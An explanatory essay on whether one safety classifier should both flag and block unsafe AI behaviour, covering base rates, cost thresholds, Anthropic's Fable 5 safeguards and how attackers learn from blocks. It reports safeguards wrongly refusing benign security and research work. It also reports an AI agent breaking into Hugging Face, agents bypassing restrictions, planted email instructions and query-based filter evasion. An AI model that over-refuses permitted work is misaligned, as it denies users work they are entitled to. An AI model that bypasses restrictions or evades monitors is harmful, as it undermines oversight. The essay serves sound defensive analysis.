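# Should the same classifier both detect and block unsafe AI behaviour?

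## What does it mean for a classifier to detect, and to block?

AI companies run classifiers alongside the models they sell. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that scores how likely a piece of text or an action is to be unsafe. It can score a user's question, the model's answer, or a command that an AI agent (a model that works through a task step by step with software tools) is about to run.

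A classifier's score has no effect until someone acts on it. A company can *block* an answer or action, which means stopping it before it takes effect, or *flag* it, which means letting it go ahead but recording that the score passed some threshold, so that a person or another program can look later. A blocking classifier is one whose score immediately determines whether something goes through, while a monitoring classifier is one whose score is only recorded for later review or action. Enforcement is the broader word for anything a company does because of a score, including blocks, warnings, switches to a weaker model and account closures.

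Blocking unsafe behaviour requires detecting it first, and published work often treats the two as one. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixed dialect called Surzhyk, counts a case as flagged whenever the service recommends either review by a moderator or a block. This is reasonable for measuring how much harm the service misses, but it doesn't distinguish false alarms that take up a moderator's time from those that deny a user an answer.

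### Thresholds and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. The catch rate is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a threshold of zero gives a perfect catch rate by flagging every case. Because a catch rate means little on its own, researchers usually report it at a fixed false-positive rate. The practical reason, according to Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, is that whoever runs the system can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

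A classifier's catch rate and false-positive rate are not enough to work out what share of its flags are correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly unsafe, which is very low in ordinary use. If 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a classifier with a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will correctly flag 90 conversations and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

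| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are right, about one in 112. With *p* for the base rate, *t* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right (its technical name is precision) is

*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

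When *p* is tiny, the term with *f* is by far the largest. A perfect catch rate would add ten true flags and still leave the share of correct flags just under 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise that share to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

The same problem arises outside AI. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the same calculation to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

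The problem is often hard to see in tests of AI classifiers, because researchers fill their test sets with attacks in order to have something to measure. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Their own detector did respectably on the usual measure, ranking a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. But they calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the clean sessions resembled attacks. A false-positive rate from a test set is therefore an unreliable guide to the rate a company will get from its own users.

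### What a wrong flag costs, and what a wrong block costs

If the classifier in the table only flags conversations, the company's reviewers have to read its 9,999 false alarms to find 90 harmful conversations. At five minutes each, the 10,089 flags would take about 840 hours to review. That is expensive, and a less obvious danger is that the reviewers stop believing the flags. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he judged from studies of control rooms in power stations and factories that most operators would have stopped trusting the alarms by the time half of them were false.

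Human reviewers' flags can also be mostly wrong when the behaviour they are looking for is rare. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) applies the same formula to human auditors and finds that, if 1% of the assignments they read contained sabotage, only 1.6% of their flags would be correct. Roughly 1% of the 10,089 conversations were harmful. Judging a chat is presumably easier than auditing a research project, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that human review solves the problem.

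The people who held the 9,999 harmless conversations need never know about the flags, because reviewers can start with the highest scores, read a sample, or run a slower check before anyone acts. If each flag triggers a block, all 9,999 people have their harmless requests refused immediately, without review. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that, because of wrongful refusals like these, safety classifiers in real use often need false-positive rates below 1%.

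The acceptable number of wrong blocks depends on what the correct ones prevent. The table gives 111 wrong refusals for each correct one, which would be far too many for stopping rude jokes but might be well worth accepting to prevent help with a biological weapon. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that the form of the intervention also matters. More false alarms may be acceptable when the intervention is a callback before a large money transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. Checking only at such high-stakes moments also raises the base rate among the cases checked, so a larger share of interventions are correct even if the classifier is no better.

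A threshold that suits flagging will usually be too low for blocking. The best classifier for one purpose can also be the wrong one for the other. *Reasoning's Razor* compares classifiers that reason in writing before they answer with classifiers that answer straight away. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but with the false-positive rate held to 1%, where a company might want to block, one safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe cases without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

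### Two things to watch for, and two times to look

A classifier can detect a person misusing a model, or a model acting against its instructions. In misuse, the problem is the request, and the model may be doing exactly what the user asked. In the other case, the user may be blameless, as when a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent bypasses a security restriction to do it. AI companies treat these as separate problems, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists protection against both misuse and misalignment among its aims.

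Blocking a suspected misuser turns away a customer, who may be innocent and may also come back with a new account. Blocking an agent interrupts work, perhaps halfway through, for a user who did nothing wrong. The base rates of misuse and agent misbehaviour may also differ, so a threshold that works for one can be useless for the other.

Some cases fall in between. An outsider can plant instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. Pramod and colleagues argue that a classifier should judge what the agent does, whoever the instructions came from, because only the agent's actions can cause the harm. In their tests, classifiers that judged actions did well on both planted instructions and harmful requests that users spread over several messages. Classifiers that judged the conversation's content did little better than chance on planted instructions.

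The other distinction is between scoring an action before it takes effect and scoring it afterwards. Scoring beforehand delays the action, so the classifier has to be quick, and it can use only what has happened so far. Scoring afterwards allows for a slow, expensive classifier that can use the complete record, but by then the harm, such as a theft, may already have happened. Abbasi and colleagues score finished sessions, and they say that their catch rate counts hijacked sessions identified, not harmful actions prevented. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI also monitored its own coding agents' sessions after they had ended, at least in March 2026.

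In long agent sessions, "before" and "after" need more careful definition. Pramod and colleagues describe a session in which an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early because the agent has done nothing yet, and routinely flagging sessions at that point would disrupt a lot of innocent work. A flag at message 71 is too late because the passwords have already been sent. They score a classifier on whether its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By that measure, all the classifiers they tested, even those that did well when a flag at any point counted, did poorly on requests spread over many messages.

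A company can block an action only if the classifier scores it beforehand, so a blocking classifier has to work quickly and without seeing what happens next. If the company only wants to record the score, the classifier can run before or after the action. Running it afterwards allows more time and lets it take into account what followed.

### Four arrangements

"Should the same classifier detect and block?" can be a question about any of these:

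1. One score with one threshold. Whatever passes the threshold gets blocked, and the list of blocks doubles as the record of what the classifier detected.
2. One score with two thresholds. A moderate score produces a flag and a high score produces a block.
3. Two classifiers trained on the same data, one for blocking and one for monitoring.
4. Two classifiers built independently, with different training data and preferably different underlying models.

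Adding a higher threshold for blocking takes almost no extra work and solves much of the problem of wrong blocks. Suppose that in the example above a stricter threshold catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly catches 0.01% of harmless ones. Blocking at that threshold stops 60 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, instead of 90 and 9,999. The other 30 harmful conversations that the classifier can detect continue but are flagged. *SkillGate* (2026), which tests tools that search for malicious instruction files in coding agents, reports a similar measure. Alongside the ordinary false-positive rate, it gives a "block-grade" rate, the share of harmless files that a tool rates as high or critical in severity, because a policy based on severity would block those files.

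A second threshold cannot find the ten harmful conversations that score low, because they fall below both thresholds. Finding them requires another source of evidence, such as a second classifier, though two classifiers can fail on the same cases, especially if they were trained on the same examples. Building them independently should help, but it means labelling more data and maintaining two systems that will sometimes disagree.

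"Separation" can also mean dividing the staff or the decision rules while keeping a single classifier. A company might give one score to separate teams, so that the team that answers for wrongly blocked customers doesn't also decide what counts as a detection. Or it might write a separate rule for acting on the score. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 paper on computer security, takes this second approach. Acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies", which treat how to respond to signals as a separate decision.

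These options are easy to confuse. Evidence that a company needs a stricter threshold for blocking is not evidence that it needs a second classifier. A second classifier also has limited use if the same people tune both to keep complaints down.

### Intrusion detection and intrusion prevention

People in network security have had this argument for decades, and they have their own names for the two jobs. The standard account is Special Publication 800-94 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007). It defines an intrusion detection system as software that automates the search for signs of a security incident, and an intrusion prevention system as software that has all the same abilities and can also try to stop the incident. The guide is old, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision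 without finishing it, but the distinction has needed little change.

On a network, detection and prevention systems differ largely in where their sensors sit. A detection system normally uses a passive sensor, which receives a copy of the traffic while the original continues to its destination. A prevention system uses an inline sensor, which all traffic must pass through, as with a firewall. A passive sensor can't reliably stop traffic. It can send messages to make both ends drop the connection, but these often arrive too late. When overwhelmed by heavy traffic, a passive sensor may miss an attack, while an inline sensor can slow or interrupt the network.

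Despite this, network engineers can use the same detector to detect and to block. Administrators can usually turn a prevention system into a detection system by switching off its prevention features. They can also choose the response for each type of alert, which is similar to using two thresholds. Scarfone and Mell advise starting a new installation with prevention disabled, since it will probably produce many false positives until someone tunes it. Some products have a simulation mode for this purpose, which records what the system would have blocked but lets the traffic through.

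An organisation can check its firewall by copying the firewall's rules into a second detection system, which then raises an alert if it sees traffic that the firewall should have stopped. This can find a misconfigured firewall but not a bad rule, because both systems use the same rules.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring" of AI agents, which closely resembles the passive sensor. The monitor collects evidence outside the agent's control loop and sends it to human overseers without feeding anything back to the agent. An alert can lead to closer observation while the run continues. The design still includes a way to stop the run when it meets preset conditions, and this must work even if the agent has realised it is being watched.

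## When must an action be blocked, and when is a flag enough?

The strongest argument for blocking whatever a classifier detects is that some harm cannot be undone. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a database, or a model explains how to make a virus more dangerous, a reviewer who reads the flag the next morning is too late to prevent it. Agents also act faster than people can read. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

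Much harm is at least partly reversible, though. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the machines the intruder had taken over, but it could not take back the internal data the intruder had already accessed. A flag can be enough for the reversible part of the harm if someone acts on it in time.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a company can ignore an action, flag it for review, or block it. Wrongly blocking a harmless action costs 1, letting an unsafe action through costs 99, and reviewing a flag costs 0.1. If the harm is reversible, a response after the review cuts the loss from 99 to 9. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. With *p* for the probability that the action is unsafe, the expected costs are:

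- ignoring it: 99*p*
- flagging it, if the harm is reversible: 0.1 + 9*p*
- flagging it, if the harm is irreversible: 0.1 + 99*p*
- blocking it: 1 − *p*, because a block is a mistake only when the action was harmless.

For reversible harm, flagging has a lower expected loss than ignoring when *p*, the chance that an action is unsafe, is above 0.11%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than flagging when *p* is above 9%. If an action has a 2% chance of being unsafe, flagging is therefore the best option, with an expected loss of 0.28, compared with 0.98 for blocking and 1.98 for ignoring.

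If the harm is irreversible, the same action should be blocked. A flag now adds 0.1 to the expected loss and prevents none of the harm, while blocking has a lower expected loss than ignoring the action whenever *p* is above 1%. This calculation doesn't count later cases, where a flag may still help because a reviewer can close the account or find a pattern of attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests.

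More generally, let *b* be the loss from a wrong block, *r* the loss from a review, *L* the full loss from an unsafe action, and *K* the loss that remains after a late response. Flagging is better than allowing the action when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds *r*/(*L* − *K*), and blocking is better than flagging above (*b* − *r*)/(*b* + *K*). If the harm is irreversible, a late response recovers nothing, so the choice is between allowing and blocking, and blocking is better above *b*/(*b* + *L*).

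The choice depends heavily on how fast reviewers respond. If they are slow and cut the loss only from 99 to 60, blocking becomes better than flagging at about 1.5% instead of 9%. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A company that responds that fast can let more of the suspicious actions go ahead with a flag.

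The size of the harm matters even more. If an unsafe answer is a million times as bad as a wrong refusal, blocking is worthwhile even when the chance that the answer is unsafe is one in a million. Almost any question on a dangerous subject could meet that threshold, so the sensible policy might be to block the whole subject.

### Two thresholds, one classifier

We can apply the same costs to the earlier example of a million conversations, of which 100 were harmful. The lower threshold caught 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, and the higher threshold caught 60 harmful and about 100 harmless.

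| Policy | Total cost, reversible harm | Total cost, irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Block above the lower threshold | 10,989 | 10,989 |
| Flag above the lower threshold | 2,809 | 10,909 |
| Block above the higher threshold, flag nothing | 4,060 | 4,060 |
| Block above the higher threshold, flag between the two | 2,353 | 5,053 |

Blocking everything above the lower threshold is worse than having no classifier, because about 0.9% of those conversations are harmful and blocking only becomes worthwhile at 1%. For reversible harm, the best policy uses both thresholds. For irreversible harm, the best policy is to block above the higher threshold and skip the reviews, at least until reviews start preventing later harm.

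This assumes that the company knows *p*. A classifier's raw score is not a probability, so the company has to estimate *p* by checking what share of real cases at each score were unsafe.

Once the harm from each kind of error has been assessed, one classifier's estimate of *p*, the probability that an action is unsafe, is enough to decide whether to ignore, flag or block it. Differences in that harm only change the thresholds. A second classifier would reduce the harm only if its estimate were better, for instance because the first performs poorly at the very low false-positive rates that blocking requires.

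Unequal costs are therefore a good reason to use two thresholds but a weak reason to use two classifiers. The case for two classifiers has to rest on something the calculation leaves out. The calculation assumes that *p* stays fixed, although attackers may change their behaviour after seeing a block, and that the company can keep measuring *p* after it starts blocking. It also doesn't address the ten harmful conversations that score below both thresholds.

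### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic has described in unusual detail where it sets a blocking threshold. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that classifiers monitor each conversation as it happens. If they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, they stop Fable 5 from answering and a weaker model answers instead.

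In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, which the classifiers learn to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Does Anthropic mean to block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out | Yes, all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models would miss | Yes, until it can better restrict access to people it trusts |
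| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Partly: it allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs, responding to incidents | No, though some get blocked by mistake |

The partial blocking in the third row, and many of the mistakes in the fourth, come from what Anthropic calls the "safety margin". Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

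The calculation gives a low blocking threshold when the possible harm is severe. Anthropic has a second reason to set the threshold low, which is to protect against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). A low threshold also blocks a wide margin of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. Many jailbreaks work only on a narrow range of requests, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches material that is probably harmless, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Flagging the requests in the margin instead of blocking them would spare harmless users but weaken this protection.

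The margin also makes "false positive" harder to define. Anthropic means to block a penetration tester's request even when the tester has a client's permission, so blocking this legitimate work is not a classifier error. Blocking a programmer's debugging session is an error, though Anthropic knew such errors would happen when it chose the boundary. Better training might reduce them, but it can't do much for the tester, whose request may read exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic says the tester and the attacker differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a classifier often can't determine either from text alone.

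The size of the margin can also depend on who is harmed by a miss. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the block therefore withheld little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but it helped end a suspension that was doing far more harm to Anthropic and all its users than some extra false alarms would.

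Anthropic went further for biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, that the result could be catastrophic, and that dangerous work is hard to distinguish from medical work. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Malicious users can therefore present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The post also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

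Given that last point, a biologist who is wrongly blocked loses nothing if she would otherwise have had no access to Fable 5 at all. But this argument gets weaker with time, because once the model is out and the classifier could be improved, the wrong block should be compared with a correct answer.

### What wrong blocks cost the people who meet them

The best-documented complaint comes from Hugging Face. After the break-in, its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. They tried commercial models first, but these blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Some of the blocking may have come from the models' own trained caution rather than the classifiers. Either way,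 Anthropic classes both log analysis and incident response as benign.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. The company finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but advised other defenders to test and prepare a model they can run themselves before an attack.

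Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws a harsher conclusion. It calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", which attackers can avoid by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. Fortune reported that the intruder in the Hugging Face case was a combination of OpenAI models, and Talos says the break-in began during a test with the guardrails deliberately removed. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback under their own control.

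Cases like this show why it is too simple to assign the same loss to every wrong block. If a defender who is refused help in the middle of an attack loses 50 instead of 1, the threshold for blocking irreversible harm rises from 1% to about 34%. A student asking a similar question out of curiosity might lose almost nothing, but the classifier applies the same threshold to both.

Smaller companies have the same trouble with more ordinary work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions to security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document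 and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. An open-weight model completed the work. When Fable 5 came out in June, a researcher quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) complained that even a request for a code review set off its safeguards.

The complaint that attackers can simply use another model affects the 99 in the calculation, because a block prevents only the extra harm that the model makes possible. If a free model would give an attacker the same help, a block prevents very little. Anthropic partly accepts this. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow much of the rest. The disagreement is about how far ahead Fable is. Talos thinks that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, whereas Anthropic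 said at the launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Both could be right about different tasks, which would favour blocking the hardest tasks and flagging the routine ones.

Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, supported the caution, telling the same reporters in June that it was better to catch too many people at first "and to relax the guardrails over time". Anthropic has also responded by giving defenders access in different ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when a user can steer the model directly. Customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but cannot ask it for an exploit. Because this restricts the model's output, it depends less on a classifier guessing the user's intent. It would not have helped Hugging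 Face, whose staff needed to ask a model their own questions about an unfamiliar attack.

AI researchers separately complained about a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for making the wrong tradeoff and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### What the published figures measure

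Anthropic has published several figures on how often its safeguards intervene, but none is a false-positive rate. At launch, it said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a count of errors. It is also an average over all users, so a security analyst may see blocks throughout the day even if people who never mention security or biology see none.

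Two benchmarks give a rough idea of how unevenly safeguards affect legitimate work, though neither resembles ordinary use. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, ran into a safety refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a more severe effect in an independent test of graduate-level science questions, where the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56%.

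The later figures are all relative. Anthropic's August update cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, made 60% fewer false blocks in cybersecurity. The model still scored about five points lower on a newer version of Terminal-Bench with its safeguards than without them, although paddo found no cybersecurity among the tasks. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 in November showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

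These percentages can't be multiplied to get a total improvement, because some count false blocks and others count all blocks. Without a starting number, they also don't show how many harmless requests are still blocked. They do suggest that many of the early blocks were avoidable. Raising the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through, but Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, roughly half of the earlier blocks added nothing to safety, and a more accurate classifier could remove them.

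## What does an attacker learn from being blocked?

The cost calculation considered one request at a time, but an attacker can change a blocked request and try again. The attacker also learns from the block that the request scored above the threshold. If the classifier only flags the request, the attacker can't tell, because the request goes through like any other.

When a company blocks visibly, an attacker learns from each request whether it crossed the threshold. Twenty such yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20), provided each answer is about equally likely to be yes or no. If the attacker expects a block 95% of the time, a block reveals little, and twenty answers carry only enough information to pick out one possibility from about 50.

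Some blocks reveal more than a yes or no. The gaming platform Roblox replaces the offending part of a chat message with hash marks, so the sender can often see which words set off the filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) advises companies to keep such feedback minimal, delay it as long as possible, and avoid returning detailed error codes or confidence scores. Facebook has hidden some of its responses from abusive users to limit what they can learn.

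### How hard is it to learn from a filter's answers?

Lowd and Meek (2005) gave an early mathematical treatment in *Adversarial Learning*, with spam filters in mind. A spammer has an ideal sales pitch, and every change to get it past the filter makes it a little less effective. Let *a*(*x*) be the loss from sending message *x* instead of the ideal one, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the filter blocks *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The spammer wants the message with the smallest *a*(*x*) among those with *c*(*x*) = 0.

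The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The spammer can then query the filter by sending any other message and seeing whether it gets through. The spammer doesn't need to map the whole boundary between blocked and allowed messages, because one good message that gets through is enough.

Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially (roughly, at a manageable rate) with the number of features the classifier uses. Their main results concern linear classifiers, including many spam filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block when the total passes a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, an attacker can use a manageable number of queries to find an unblocked input that is as close as they like to the best one for their purposes.

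The problem is harder if each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email. Even working out whether a particular feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets past the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning all the weights.

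At the other extreme, Lowd and Meek imagine a filter that lets through only two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by an impossibly long search, because seeing how the filter treats one message doesn't help predict how it treats the rest. Nobody could use such a filter for email. A useful classifier has to treat similar messages similarly, which also lets an attacker learn from its answers.

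They tested the idea on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. They simulated 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker could add or remove. More than half of the successful attacks found a message within 17% of the lowest possible cost. 16% of attacks against one filter and 28% against the other never got started.

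Sending 9,000 test messages by hand would be impractical, but this number probably overstates the difficulty. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say an attacker who knew the field could use far fewer queries. Someone misusing an AI model may also accept any request that works, even a clumsy one. But the simulated filters never changed, and Lowd and Meek left open how well an attacker would do against a filter that is noisy or often retrained. Retraining may fix a weakness that an attacker has found, though probably not if it mainly makes the filter more permissive.

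### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others. An attacker who can make 20 tries without penalty has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one through. If the company closes the account after three blocks, the attacker fails whenever the first three tries are all blocked, so the chance of success is 14% (1 − 0.95^3).

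Real tries are not independent, which can help either side. Sending the same request again will usually produce the same score. If the classifier always catches the same 95% of attackers' requests and always misses the rest, repeating a request twenty times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each block does much better than the simple calculation suggests. The last row of this table assumes the catch rate starts at 95% and falls by five percentage points with each try.

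| How the tries are related | Success within 3 tries | Within 10 tries | Within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request every time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent tries | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| The attacker learns from each block | 27% | 97% | 100% |

The five-point fall is invented, but the direction is realistic. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that people have no reason to reword a harmful text that already gets through. They learn from a block which texts need rewording. Chai and colleagues also collected earlier results on how much rewording helps, which vary widely. In one study, the accuracy of a hate-speech classifier fell from 91.8% to 13.1%. In another, rewritten misinformation fooled the classifier only 15.7% of the time.

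The 14% also assumes the attacker has only one account. Someone with seven accounts gets 21 tries before losing them all, which brings the chance of success back up to 66% even if they learn nothing from being blocked. Bursztein says limits on how often a user can try have been a major cause of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. The limit still helps because accounts cost money, but how much depends on their price.

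### What a silent record gains from repeated attempts

If the company only flags requests, repetition works against the attacker. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker and everyone sends 20 requests. The classifier flags 95% of the attacker's requests and 1% of everyone else's, again independently.

| Flags on the account | Share of such accounts that belong to attackers |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.05% |
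| At least 3 | 9% |
| At least 4 | 70% |
| At least 5 | 99% |

A classifier can therefore identify attackers quite reliably from their history, even if nearly all its individual flags are wrong. This again assumes that false flags on the same account are independent, but a penetration tester may set off the classifier with nearly every request. An account with five flags could easily belong to a tester, so a reviewer would still have to check it.

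The bigger drawback is that every request in this record went through. If the company closes an account at the fifth flag, the attacker has already received about five harmful answers. If it instead blocks flagged requests and closes the account after the third block, an attacker who keeps trying until then gets 0.16 harmful answers on average. One answer may be enough to give an attacker a recipe for a biological weapon, and nothing a reviewer learns from the next four can make up for that. With spam, five messages hardly matter, and knowing which account to watch may well be worth more than stopping them.

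A company that blocks requests can also log the blocks. But if the same classifier does both, the log omits the attempt that finally worked, because the classifier missed it. Any later requests that reuse the same wording will be missing from the log too. Silent monitoring gives the attacker less reason to change the wording.

### How people on social platforms respond to blocks

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016), the best-known field study of this kind of adaptation, examined 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Instagram had stopped users from searching for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and had put warnings on others. Users then took up misspelled versions of the restricted tags, and the misspellings became more elaborate over time. The groups using the misspelled tags showed 15–30% more participation and support than those using the original tags.

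The study shows that the restrictions failed to break up the community, but it doesn't establish that they backfired. The members who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed, in which case they would have been more active anyway. The comparison also leaves out people who searched for a restricted tag, found nothing and gave up.

The new spellings may even have helped its members find each other. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of posts about self-injury on TikTok, finds that coded expressions get posts past moderation and also make them easier for other members to discover. Outsiders are unlikely to search for a term they have never heard of.

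In 2025, TikTok banned the hashtag #SkinnyTok after European regulators warned that it promoted extreme weight loss, but The Public's Radio's *TikTok bans SkinnyTok but content promoting unhealthy eating persists* reported that such material was still easy to find. A misspelled version quickly replaced the hashtag, according to the headline of Marie Claire's *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok, But ‘Skniytok’ Quickly Took Its Place*.

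Hashtag bans affect everyone at once, so they give only a rough picture of how one person reacts to a block. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and two colleagues recorded about two million chat messages from 105,214 users in four games. Roblox's filter had masked all or part of about 4% of the messages. They then read the 12,612 messages in the histories of 94 users whose messages the filter had masked repeatedly. These users typically responded to a block by rewording the message, and they refined their methods over time. Some openly experimented with what the filter would allow, and one of them complained in the chat about what it was masking.

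Kaushik and Hasan studied only users with at least seven masked messages, so their data covers persistent offenders and can't be used to estimate how many people stopped after one block. The study suggests that learning from blocks takes no technical skill, since many of Roblox's users are children.

Some people get around moderation in other ways. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, and found coded terms in at least 11% of them. Many of these terms were everyday phrases with a second meaning, so a platform could hardly block them without also removing many harmless videos.

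### Blocks also make attacks more expensive

Even if an attacker gets through, it may have taken ten tries, and the message that gets through may be less useful. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this loss of usefulness in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They disguised 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways and to five degrees. They then asked seven language models whether each sentence was misinformation and what the disguised words had originally been.

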